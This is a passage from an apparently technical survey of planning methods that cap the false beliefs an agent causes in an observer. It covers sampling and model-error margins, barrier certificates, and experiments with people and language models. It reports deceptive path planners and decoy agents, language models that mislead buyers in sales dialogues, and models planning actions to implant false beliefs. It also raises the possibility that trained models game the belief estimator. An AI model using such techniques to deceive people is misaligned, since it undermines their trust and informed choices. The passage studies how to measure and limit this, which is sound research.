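A planner that simulates an observer at every node repeats much of the same work in each decision. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, ConstrainedZero does some of this work offline by training a neural network to estimate whether a belief meets a chance limit. During planning, the search compares the estimate with a threshold that it keeps adjusting, and excludes actions that appear too dangerous. ConstrainedZero applies the limit from every belief it considers, so it also avoids the rover's inconsistency.

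To adapt this to an observer, the designer would define failure as her false belief exceeding the cap at some point in the rest of the plan. The network would need both the observer's current belief and the agent's own as inputs. It would have to learn abrupt changes like the one at the robot's corridor, where the observer's odds determine whether the robot reaches a dead end or can finish safely. An error near such a change could make a dead end look safe.

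The guarantee then depends on the network. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that nobody knows how large its error will be when real data differ from the simulated data, or how complex a network must be to make the error negligible. Both objections are stronger for human observers. The training data would come from a simulated observer, so the network could predict the simulated observer's beliefs perfectly and still be wrong about a real person's. The deletion method relies on the same simulated observer, but it calculates her beliefs directly, so it adds no network error.

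*Shielding*, a related technique, uses a separate program to block forbidden actions. Zhitnikov and Indelman warn that if the shield acts only outside the search, the planner's plans will still rely on actions that the shield will later block. A robot might then choose a long route to reach a shortcut that the shield won't let it take.

### Training a policy by gradient

All of these searches assume a fixed-model observer, because a policy-aware observer's beliefs depend on the whole policy, which the planner has not yet chosen. A *policy-gradient* method can handle a policy-aware observer because it starts from a complete policy and improves it in small steps.

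Let the policy have adjustable parameters φ, and let π_φ(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. The planner simulates many runs τ under the current policy. The gradient of the expected cost J, which gives the direction in which J rises fastest, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{cost}(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\varphi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Moving against this gradient makes the actions in high-cost runs less likely. For a fixed-model observer, the planner can compute a second gradient the same way, with her false belief in place of the cost, because her beliefs about a given run do not change with the policy. The planner adds the two gradients, multiplying the second by λ, and takes a small step against the sum. It then raises λ if the average false belief exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

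For a policy-aware observer, changing φ also changes what she believes after seeing the same thing. Let Z be the true hypothesis, Y everything she observes, and q_φ(Z | Y) her posterior on the truth. Her *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty that remains on average after she has seen Y, is

$$H(Z \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q_\varphi(Z \mid Y)\big]$$

This is also her average KL divergence from the truth, provided that her prior is correct. A designer who wants to protect a secret would keep it high, and one who wants to limit false belief would keep it low. Its gradient has two parts:

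$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln q_\varphi(Z \mid Y) \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\varphi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln q_\varphi(Z \mid Y)\big]$$

The second part is zero because, for each observation, the average of ∇ln q over the possible truths is the gradient of the sum of her probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The planner therefore needs only simulated runs and the posterior on the truth at the end of each run. It must recalculate that posterior from the current policy after every update.

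The cancellation depends on using entropy and averaging over all possible truths. If the designer instead limits the average false mass, 1 − q, or cares only about runs in which the goal is A, the second part generally remains, and the planner must also calculate how the posterior changes with φ. Entropy also fails for a fixed-model observer, because her belief has the same entropy after S, which misleads her, as after L, which informs her. For this observer, the designer has to limit −ln q(truth) directly.

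A gradient method improves a policy only locally. For example, suppose robots bound for A and B are equally common, and each can show a red or a blue light. A robot bound for A incurs a penalty of 0.2 for showing blue, and a robot bound for B incurs the same penalty for showing red. If robots bound for A show red and those bound for B show blue, they incur no penalty and the observer can tell where each robot is going.

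Now suppose training starts with red shown by 10% of robots bound for A and 90% of those bound for B. Showing red slightly more often when the goal is A would lower the average cost at a rate of 0.1, but it would raise the observer's entropy at a rate of 1.1, because red currently indicates B. With a multiplier of 1, the method therefore makes robots bound for A show red less often and, by the same reasoning, makes robots bound for B show it more often. Training ends with blue for A and red for B, which is equally informative but costs 0.2 on every run.

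To move gradually to the better arrangement, the robots would have to pass through a policy in which both groups show red equally often. The observer would learn nothing from the light, and her entropy would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Under any limit below that, the acceptable policies form two separate sets, and a method that takes small steps and respects the limit can't cross between them. In this one-step problem, a privacy requirement that her entropy stay above some level doesn't create this gap, because any mixture of two policies that meet the requirement also meets it. Capping entropy instead of requiring a minimum can therefore make local optimization less reliable. Starting from several policies helps, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

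The policy may also violate the limit during training, because the multiplier rises only after a violation. These violations don't harm real observers if training takes place in simulation. The multiplier may still have been oscillating when training stopped, so the designer should freeze the finished policy and test it on new simulated runs.

### How the methods compare

The robot experiments in the table limited the robot's own belief, so they test the algorithms without testing any model of an observer.

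| Method | Kind of limit | Guarantee | Largest problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early acceptance and rejection | Chance limit on a fixed sequence of actions | Same verdict as simulating every sampled future | 30 paths with 300 sampled futures each |
| Tree search with deletion | Every-case limit | All beliefs sampled so far comply; one version converges to the best value | Robot and puck with four continuous coordinates, 1,500 queries per decision |
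| Dual-ascent search | Average limit | Compliance only at convergence | Vacuum cleaner with six actions, up to 50 decisions, 1,000 queries each |
| ConstrainedZero | Chance limit | Depends on the accuracy of the trained network | Zhitnikov and Indelman did not test it |
| Policy gradient with a multiplier | Average limit, including average KL | A local optimum at best | Two goals and two lights, worked by hand |

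## How much stricter must the working limit be than the intended one?

If a planner keeps the predicted belief at or below 0.7, the observer's real belief stays there only if the prediction is right. The prediction may be wrong because it is estimated from sampled futures and because the observer model may be inaccurate. To allow for these errors, the designer can give the planner a stricter limit than the intended one. The gap between the two limits is the *margin*. Its size depends on the source of the error, and several margins together can leave the agent with no useful action that the limit permits. Most of the figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

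### Sampling error

When an observer has too many hypotheses to list, a planner can represent her belief by random samples from it. The share of samples in which a falsehood is true then estimates her belief in that falsehood. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often an estimate q̂ from n independent samples misses the true value q by d or more:

$$P\big(|\hat{q} - q| \ge d\big) \le 2e^{-2nd^2}$$

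For d = 0.05, the right side drops to 5% at n = 738. A planner with 738 samples should therefore keep its estimate at or below 0.65 if the intended cap is 0.7. Only an underestimate can cause the planner to exceed the cap unknowingly, so it can drop the factor of 2 and use 600 samples instead. Halving the margin to 0.025 requires four times as many samples.

The 95% confidence applies to a single belief. To be 95% sure about all 20 beliefs along a plan, the planner can allow each estimate a failure rate of only 0.25%, which takes 1,337 samples per belief with the two-sided formula.

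Zhitnikov and Indelman's planners represent beliefs with particle filters, which may need many more samples. A particle filter draws its samples, or particles, from an earlier belief and then reweights them by how well each explains the new evidence. Suppose a falsehood has a prior of 0.01, so about 7 of 738 particles represent it. The observer then sees evidence 100 times as likely under the falsehood as under the truth, and her belief in the falsehood rises to 0.50. But about one time in seven, the falsehood will by chance have four particles or fewer, and the planner will estimate her belief at 0.35 or less. That error is at least three times the margin of 0.05. Many filters also replace low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. These copies are not independent samples, and a hypothesis that loses all its particles can't regain any when later evidence supports it.

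The planner only estimates the share of futures that break the cap, so a chance limit needs its own margin. With 300 simulated futures and ε = 0.05, a simple count allows 15 violations. To be 95% sure that the true share is at most 5%, the planner should allow only 8. Trying many plans weakens this guarantee. If 30 candidate plans each broke the cap in just over 5% of futures, the chance that at least one would pass the stricter test would be about 65%.

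### An observer who reads the evidence differently

No number of samples corrects a wrong observer model. Suppose the designer trusts each likelihood ratio only to within a factor of k, so that evidence the model says doubles the observer's odds might really multiply them by up to 2k. After t steps, her real odds may be k^t times the predicted ones. To keep her belief at or below c, the planner must keep its prediction at or below

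$$c_t = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,k^t}$$

With c = 0.7 and k = 2, the working cap is 0.538 after one step, 0.368 after two and 0.226 after three. In the three-route example, the observer sees one leg, so the predicted belief of 0.6 for route M exceeds the cap of 0.538. The delivery robot therefore has to take route L, whose path cost is 1.5 higher. Route M would have been acceptable with an error factor k of up to 1.56.

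After three steps, the working cap is well below a prior of 0.5. If the agent's actions carried no evidence according to the model, the prediction would stay at 0.5 and break the limit. The agent must therefore clarify first, and if it can't do so strongly enough, it has no admissible plan. A clarifying step must also be stronger than the possible error. The steps that halved the observer's odds in earlier examples would not be guaranteed to lower them here, because a predicted ratio of 1/2 could really be 1.

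This calculation assumes that every error goes in the worst direction, but the planner can assign probabilities to the errors instead. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be twice or half the predicted value, independently of the others. Then all three errors raise the observer's odds with probability 0.125. If the belief after the third step may exceed the cap with probability ε = 0.15, the planner can ignore that case. In the next worst case, the odds are too high by a factor of 2, so the working cap is 0.538 instead of 0.226. With ε = 0.05, the planner can't ignore the worst case, so the working cap is 0.226 again.

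It is hard to justify assuming that errors are independent for a person watching a robot, since someone who expects too much efficiency will probably do so at every step. A third treatment lists several complete observer models and requires the plan to satisfy the limit under every one. The table shows the observer's belief in B after each route when only her rationality setting β changes.

| β | After S | After M | After L |
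|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

If β could be any of these values, only L stays within a cap of 0.7 for every observer. If a designer gave β = 2 a probability of 0.25, a chance limit with ε = 0.3 could allow M, but one with ε = 0.05 could not.

Checking a plan against a list of possible observers can also permit plans that a step-by-step worst-case check rejects. Suppose the robot meets two such junctions and takes L at the first and S at the second. The observer ends with a belief of 0.48, 0.50 or 0.61, depending on β, so the plan is acceptable for all three observers. A planner given only the range of each ratio must combine the weakest reading of L, from β = 0.5, with the strongest reading of S, from β = 2. It predicts a belief of up to 0.91 and rejects the plan, although none of the three observers uses both values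 of β. However, a planner that uses the list must track one belief per observer, and it gives no guarantee for observers whose reasoning is not on the list.

### When the proof needs room

A designer may want a proof that the observer's belief will never exceed the cap, without simulating every history. Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, give a method for an intruder who sees a system's actions and observations and tries to infer a secret. They look for a function G of the intruder's belief b, called a *barrier certificate*, with three properties:

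$$G(b) < 0 \;\text{ at every possible initial belief}$$

$$G(b) > 0 \;\text{ at every belief above the cap}$$

$$G(b') \le G(b) \;\text{ whenever one action and observation change } b \text{ to } b'$$

The value of G starts below zero and never rises, so the intruder's belief can't reach the region where G is positive. Their version of the guarantee for all time requires G to fall strictly at each step. The same argument bounds an observer's false belief if the falsehoods replace the secret states.

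A certificate is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so failing to find one doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. One reason is that the last property covers every action the agent could take, including ones it never would. For the observer whose odds double after a misleading step and halve after a clarifying one, three misleading steps would raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.89, so no certificate can show that every plan stays within a cap of 0.7. Yet a policy that misleads her only when her odds are at most 1, and otherwise clarifies, never raises her belief above 0.67.

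*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats verifying one fixed policy as a separate problem, in which the conditions need to cover only the actions that policy chooses. A safe policy can still fail these conditions, because a computer has to search a limited family of functions, in this case polynomials. The program must also show that certain expressions are never negative by writing them as sums of squares, which isn't possible for every non-negative polynomial.

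No single polynomial in the observer's belief that ignores time, whatever its degree, can certify the safe policy that alternates between misleading and clarifying. For any odds o above 1/2 and up to 1, this policy raises the odds to 2o and then returns them to o. Since G may never rise, it must have the same value at both. Only constant polynomials have that property, and a constant can't be negative at a belief of 0.5 and positive above 0.7. A step function would certify the policy. A quadratic would too if the conditions had to hold only at 0.5 and 0.67, the two beliefs this observer actually holds, but they must also hold at beliefs she never reaches.

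Enclosing the reachable beliefs in a simpler region can exclude some of the unreachable ones from the check. Ahmadi and colleagues do this with a function that falls at every step, so a belief that starts inside the region stays inside. The region may still include beliefs that no history produces, and the check fails if any of these are above the cap. They also build certificates from separate pieces for each action, which is easier to compute but, as they acknowledge, may be more conservative.

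Uncertain likelihoods make the search harder. Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, let transition or observation probabilities lie anywhere in stated intervals and require the certificate to work for every value. This requirement applies to each step separately, so the probabilities may change from one step to the next, as in the worst case that ruled out L followed by S.

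Published certificates still need checking against direct calculation. Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues test their method on Wu and Lin's problem of hiding extreme stock levels from a supplier. They report certified caps on the supplier's belief, ranging from 0.93 with quadratics down to 0.69 with polynomials of degree 10. But the initial probabilities they print add up to 0.5. If these are scaled to add up to 1, Bayes' rule gives the supplier a belief of 0.92 after one purchase of the second size and a long interval, and 0.94 after another, which is above every cap they report. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it means the reported caps aren't evidence of how tight certificates are in practice.

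### Measuring the margin

A designer can measure how far off predictions are instead of assuming an error factor. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) do this for robots whose movements differ from the planner's model. They use *conformal prediction*, which turns a set of measured errors into a margin without assuming how the errors arise.

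The method starts with 100 calibration problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, a planner produces 10 control sequences that succeed according to the model. The method runs these on the true system, which is a simulation in the tests, and records the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step of any sequence. That distance is the problem's score. For a 90% guarantee, the margin is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by the margin, and solves the new problem with the same model.

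If new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, the real path stays within the margin in at least 90% of them. In theory, each score should cover every control sequence that succeeds under the model, so using 10 sequences is an approximation. In tests with a simulated quadrotor, about 55% of plans made without a margin reached the goal safely, compared with about 80% with a 30% guarantee and 100% with a 90% guarantee.

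The guarantee is an average over problems, as Natraj and colleagues emphasize, so one kind of problem could account for most of the failures. It also covers problems where the planner finds no plan. If the planner found plans for only half the problems, a 10% failure rate overall could mean a 20% failure rate among the plans it returned. Their tests showed no such effect.

For false beliefs, the score could be the largest amount by which a real observer's belief ever exceeds the prediction. If the 91st smallest score were 0.12, a cap of 0.7 would become 0.58, and the robot could no longer take M. The result is a chance limit with ε = 0.1, where the probability is taken over observers and situations together.

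Collecting the data would be demanding, because the designer would need to recruit observers like those the robot will meet, show them plans in situations like those it will face, and ask what they believe at several points. The questions may change what people believe, and a person who has watched one run is no longer a fresh observer for the next. The plans must also cover what the planner might choose later. If every calibration run used L, the margin would provide no guarantee for M. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 independent cases, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them, so one unusual observer could determine it. If people later learn how the robot chooses its routes, they no longer resemble the calibration group, and the guarantee no longer holds.

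A margin measured this way includes sampling error and errors in the likelihoods, provided the calibration runs used the same planner and settings. Adding separate margins for these errors would count them twice.

### What a stricter cap costs

How much usefulness is lost to a margin depends on where the cap starts. Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2022) report figures from real smartwatch data in *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing*. At each step, a user shares a reading from one of four sensors. She wants a service provider to learn whether she is sitting, standing or walking, but not whether she is smoking, drinking or doing neither. As in their earlier study, the cap covers every possible secret. A learned policy chooses which sensor to use and when to stop, and a separate neural network stands in for the provider in the tests.

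| Cap | Provider identifies the useful activity | Provider identifies the secret | Average steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.4% | 41.2% | 3.12 |
| 0.65 | 77.4% | 46.2% | 5.60 |
| 0.8 | 78.4% | 54.3% | 7.15 |
| 0.95 | 85.3% | 65.3% | 8.64 |

If the intended cap is 0.8, a margin of 0.15 lowers the working cap to 0.65 and reduces useful accuracy by one percentage point. If the intended cap is 0.65, the same margin lowers the working cap to 0.5, which reduces useful accuracy by 33 points and makes the secret only 5 points harder to identify. The provider recognized walking 88% of the time at a cap of 0.65 and 6% of the time at 0.5. A designer who tested only the higher caps would conclude that margins barely reduce useful accuracy.

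These results come from one dataset. Training enforced the cap with a large penalty on estimated beliefs, so the real beliefs may sometimes have exceeded it. The cap also restricts belief in the true secret as well as in false ones. The figures therefore measure how much a cap hinders an agent that wants to inform, but not how much false belief it prevents.

In the earlier study, Erdemir and colleagues have the user stop only when the adversary's belief reaches the threshold, so the last release can push the belief past it. If one release can multiply the odds on a secret by up to 4, a user who wants to keep the belief at or below 0.7 must stop as soon as it exceeds 0.368. She needs a much smaller margin if she checks the possible outcomes of each release beforehand and refuses only releases that could push the belief above 0.7.

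### When only silence or full disclosure remains

Even moderate margins add up quickly. For a cap of 0.7, an error factor of 2 over one step gives 0.538, and a sampling margin of 0.05 lowers that to 0.488. An observer who starts at 0.5 is then already above the working cap, so the agent has to lower her belief. The simplest check is to compare the working cap with the prior. If the margin grows over time, the designer should repeat the check for every step, because a plan that looks admissible at the start may otherwise lead to a dead end.

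A second calculation applies when the cap on total false mass must hold whichever hypothesis is true. Like the judge in the prosecutor example, the observer must then give at least 1 − c to every hypothesis she still considers possible. With n hypotheses still open, this requires

$$n(1-c) \le 1, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For three possible goals, the lowest workable cap is 0.667. An intended cap of 0.7 is above this, but a sampling margin of 0.05 lowers it to 0.65, so the agent can no longer leave all three goals open and must rule out at least one completely. If every action has a positive likelihood under every goal, as on the three routes, no action can rule out a goal, and the agent has no admissible plan.

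In larger problems, the designer can run the planner once without the task reward to find the lowest level of belief in the falsehood that any plan can guarantee. For the three routes, this is 0.2. A working cap just above that figure leaves only the most informative plan. Lowering the cap in small steps also shows how quickly it rules out plans.

An overly strict movement cap is harder to notice, because uninformative silence always satisfies it and the planner never reports that it has no plan. The only sign is that the agent rarely acts. The designer therefore has to record how often the agent completes its task, as well as how often it respects the limit. Natraj and colleagues likewise report both the share of problems for which their planner finds a plan and the share of those plans that succeed. As their guarantee becomes stricter, the first share falls and the second rises, so reporting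 only the second would make the strictest setting look best.

The original problem may have a solution when the tightened one has none. Running the planner again with the intended cap can show whether the margins are the cause. If it now finds a plan, the designer can look for the margin that is easiest to reduce. Using more samples shrinks the sampling margin but takes more computing time, and verifying one policy instead of all of them may make a proof much less conservative. The margin for the observer's likelihoods is harder to reduce because that requires measurements of real observers, which may show that the error is larger than the designer assumed.

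## What have experiments with people and language models measured?

To measure a margin, a designer must find out how far an observer's real beliefs differ from the predicted ones. Whether a limit is worth having depends partly on how much reward the agent gives up to respect it. Six studies from 2021 to 2026 provide some evidence on these points. None of them tests a hard cap on an observer's posterior, and only one compares an observer model's probabilities with the ones people stated.

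### Guessing where an agent is going

*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports two experiments with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments tested whether the planner's deceptive paths also mislead people. These paths make a decoy goal seem more likely than the true one to the modelled observer.

The experiment with two goals had 320 participants. Each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path through a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles, named the goal they thought the agent was heading for, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The path came from the paper's planner, one that visits the decoy before turning to the true goal, one that makes small deceptive changes to the shortest path, or a baseline that takes the shortest path. There were 16 groups of 20 people, one for each combination of planner and percentage.

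The paper's planner caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the planner that makes small changes. Its paths still misled people halfway along, as did those that visit the decoy first. The observer model was therefore accurate enough for the planner to find paths that mislead people. This is some evidence that a planner could use a similar model to avoid such paths.

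To enforce a cap, however, the planner also has to predict how strongly people will believe something, and their guesses about the goal reveal little about that. If the observer at the junction names the more likely goal, she will name B whether her belief in B is 0.6, after route M, or 0.8, after route S, but a cap of 0.7 permits only M. Confidence ratings might separate the two cases, but nobody knows what probability a rating of 4 out of 5 stands for. The experiments also used small groups. If half of a group of 20 guesses wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

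The experiment with four goals had 240 participants and compared three planners at four points along the path, again with 20 people per group. The planner that visits a decoy first happened to choose the shortest path here, so it also served as the baseline. Participants now also named their second most likely goal, which gives more information about the total false mass than a single guess. If people name goals in order of probability, a wrong first guess shows only that the true goal has probability at most 1/2. If both guesses are wrong, the true goal ranks third or lower, so its probability is at most 1/3 and the false mass is at least 2/3.

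Asking people for a second guess also changed the result. On first guesses alone, the paper's planner misled people significantly more than the shortest path did, but not significantly more than the planner that makes small changes. When people counted as deceived only if both guesses were wrong, the paper's planner was significantly more deceptive than either. An experiment that asked only for the most likely goal would not have shown this difference between the two planners, which matters under a cap on total false mass.

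### Observers who expect to be deceived

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, asked people for probabilities in a study of agents that try to hide which of several destinations they are heading for. An honest agent takes the best path. One deceptive agent chooses moves that keep a simulated observer as undecided as possible while still making progress. Another mixes useful moves with moves that make little sense for any destination.

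The main measure is the probability the observer assigns to the most likely false destination minus the probability she assigns to the true one. An observer who assigns 0.5 to the true destination and 0.3 and 0.2 to two false ones scores −0.2, and a positive score means that she thinks a false destination is more likely than the true one. With a simulated observer who does not suspect deception, the average score was −0.24 for the honest agent and between −0.16 and −0.01 for the deceptive agents. Even with the deceptive agents, then, this observer on average thought the true destination slightly more likely than any false one.

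Sixty-nine people then judged similar paths. Liu and colleagues told them that the agent might be hiding its destination and showed each 38 partial paths, cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of the full length. Overall, people were less accurate than the simulated observer, even about the honest agent. After a quarter of the path, they did little better than chance. At 75%, the simulated observer on average favoured the true destination for every deceptive agent, but people still favoured a false one.

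A planner that relied on this simulated observer would therefore tend to underestimate people's false beliefs, concluding that an observer had worked out the truth when she was still mistaken. This is dangerous because the planner could exceed a cap on false beliefs without detecting it. The measured error can't be used as a general safety margin, because the study averaged over many maps and its participants had little reason to try hard. They earned $4 and took 11.5 minutes on average, or about 18 seconds per path.

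Early in the path, people on average judged even the honest agent deceptive. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected a bluff. Guessing could also produce this result. Someone who picks one of three destinations at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores +1 two-thirds of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages +1/3. If the study calculated a score for each person before averaging, near-random answers would make any agent look deceptive. A comparison group that received no warning would have helped distinguish suspicion from guessing.

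Suspicion would still matter to a planner. These participants knew that deception was possible but did not know the agent's policy, so they were neither policy-aware nor the unsuspecting observers that most planners assume. Suppose the observer at the junction thinks that one robot in four acts as if it were heading for the other goal. Her belief in B is then 0.35 instead of 0.2 after the honest route L, and 0.65 instead of 0.8 after S. A cap of 0.7 on that belief would now permit S, while a cap of 0.3 would rule out even L. Suspicion weakens both honest and misleading signals, so warning observers changes which plans comply.

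### The cost of misleading and the cost of a limit

Kim and colleagues also measured how much reward their simulated computer network keeps while misleading the adversary. The network has five agents; one or two are real and the rest are decoys. Each agent's condition ranges from normal to breached, and at each step the agent can wait, defend itself or reset. The adversary watches recorded runs, infers what each agent seems to be rewarded for, and attacks the one that looks most valuable.

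One version of the paper reports that all three kinds of deception kept at least 97% of the optimal reward, and a newer version reports at least 98%. In the newer results, steering the adversary towards a chosen decoy reduced the reward by about 0.1%, while causing any mistaken identification reduced it by 1% to 2%. The adversaries were all learning algorithms, so the results don't show whether the same behaviour would deceive people.

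These percentages measure the reward given up to mislead the adversary. The reward lost to a limit on false belief can be completely different: it is the best reward without the limit minus the best reward with it. In this network, the policy with the highest reward already revealed the real agent in almost every run, so requiring the adversary's best guess to be right would not have reduced the reward. On the three routes, by contrast, the lowest-cost route is the misleading one, and a cap of 0.7 raises the cost from 4 to 5.5 (38%).

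The study suggests that policies with nearly the same reward can leave an observer with very different beliefs. If that is common, an honest policy may earn almost as much reward as the best policy, even where the best policy misleads. But the result depends heavily on the decoys, whose rewards Kim and colleagues set at 1% of a real agent's. A real agent loses 5 units of reward for each step it defends itself, while a decoy loses only 0.05, so the decoys can pretend with almost no loss of reward.

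An agent that has to mislead by its own movements can end up travelling much farther. On some of Liu and colleagues' maps, the agent that mixed in senseless moves travelled more than four times as far as the honest one. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a trip through Manhattan, based on real travel times, in which the agent must have a probability of at least 0.8 of arriving in time. The agent goes straight to its goal when it has 30 minutes, but heads towards the decoy first when it has 40. In cases like these, an agent whose only goal was the trip would have no reason to deceive, and a limit on false belief would make its trip little or no worse.

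The cap is likely to reduce the agent's reward more when that reward depends on the observer's decision. The prosecutor's conviction rate fell from 60% to 30% once the cap forced him to reveal everything, and more efficient planning could not have recovered the difference.

### Removing the reason to influence a belief

Before anyone trained language models against a measure of false belief, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared two ways of training an agent not to deceive. It used small games in which each player makes one decision. In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.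 The target attacks whenever the signaller retreats, so the signaller does best by always defending. A weak signaller that defends looks strong and so avoids an attack.

The method of *path-specific objectives* represents the game as a diagram of causes and effects and deletes the arrow from the signaller's choice to the target's. During training, the target then no longer responds to the signaller, whose only remaining incentive is the 1 unit for acting according to its type. The signaller learns the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Calculated from the payoffs, this policy earns 2.8 on average, compared with 2.9 for always defending. It earns only about 3% less overall because the signaller is rarely weak, but a weak signaller loses half its reward.

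The method removes one reason for changing a belief but doesn't limit the belief itself, so an agent trained this way can still mislead as a side effect. For example, the delivery robot's costs don't depend on the observer, so there is no arrow to delete, and the robot would still take S.

Path-specific objectives also remove any reason to inform the target. In the other game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to the target, who bets on the true one. The signaller usually earns most when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it earns more if the target bets on a particular wrong number. All its reward depends on the target's bet, so the signaller learned nothing useful once the arrow was removed.

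Sahbane and colleagues therefore proposed a form of shielding that checks whole policies during training. It tests each improved policy in every possible situation and rejects any policy that deceives the target in at least one. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. This method works more like a constraint, but training has to start from a safe policy, and testing every situation is practical only in very small problems.

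The shield also treats belief as all-or-nothing. The target counts as believing that the signaller is strong if it acts as though it had seen that the signaller is strong, and would have acted differently had it seen that the signaller is weak. A limit on probabilities can give a different result. If every signaller defends, a Bayesian target who knows this learns nothing and stays 0.9 sure that the signaller is strong. A movement cap permits this policy because the target's belief doesn't move. A level cap of 0.7 forbids it because, when the signaller is weak, the target is 0.9 sure of something false.

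### Penalizing false belief in conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues measured and then penalized the false beliefs that language models cause in longer conversations. Their simulated speakers sell a house, give nutrition advice, raise money for charity or bargain over a set of items. The formal model represents the world as a list of true-or-false facts, and the speaker may assert, deny or leave out each one. The listener is naive and assumes that any stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1, a buyer who thinks the house has a garage with probability 0.5 raises that probability to 0.9 when the seller mentions a garage, even though the seller has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

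The experiments used a language model instead of this formula to estimate the listener's beliefs from the dialogue and the listener's private information. Belief misalignment computed from these estimates also matched people's ratings of deceptiveness better than any measure based on the speaker's statements. It correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for the share of statements that another model judged false. This gives some support to limiting false beliefs instead of false statements, since a seller can mislead a buyer with carefully chosen truths.

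The comparison does not validate the belief estimates, because the raters judged how deceptive the speaker was and nobody asked human buyers what they believed about the house. An estimate could be consistently 0.2 too low and still correlate perfectly with the ratings, but a planner that used it would exceed its cap on false beliefs.

Ordinary training for helpfulness did not reliably reduce misalignment. Further training to follow instructions reduced misalignment in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.49 in the house task. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the same training raised misalignment in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67. The results may differ between tasks because a seller gains from a buyer's false beliefs, while a nutritionist generally doesn't gain from a client's.

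Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller model on the house task with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Each reward came at the end of a conversation, so the training could penalize a false impression that built up over several replies. The table shows average results for some of the models. Both measures range from 0 to 1. PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms.

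| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of example dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE, to reduce misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model, and by 74% compared with the original model before training. Average task reward fell by about a quarter, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in task performance. Imitating filtered dialogues lowered misalignment by 40% from the original model with no loss of reward. In this task, the first reductions in false belief seem to have lowered reward very little, while further reductions lowered it much more.

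Even the later loss of task reward may be overstated. The paper says that its training reward combines success at the task with a penalty for deception, but it labels the PPO run as minimizing deception and describes belief misalignment as the reward. If that run did not reward getting the buyer to come to the showing, part of the loss is due to that omission. A limit would be the highest task reward achievable at a given level of false belief, which could be higher than 0.40.

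The result is also an average, and at least one score must have been above 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, because misalignment after PPO had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The evaluation used the same measure that the training had reduced, so the results don't show whether people would find the trained models' conversations less deceptive, or whether the models had partly learned to get favorable belief estimates from the language model that made them.

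Telling a model to be truthful was less effective than training. With that instruction, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google had a misalignment score of 0.33, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75, the highest in the comparison.

### Planning actions that produce a belief

A language model can also change beliefs by controlling what others see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan to do this. The model receives a list of beliefs to produce and can move characters between rooms, move objects, or change an object's state. The characters do nothing on their own and learn only from what they witness. To make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is not, the model can bring both there, send Liam out, and then move Ava elsewhere. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and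 some combine up to three such tasks.

Six models attempted 600 tasks, made from 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people who had passed two simple tests each attempted 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people, though its success rate varied more between settings than theirs did. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

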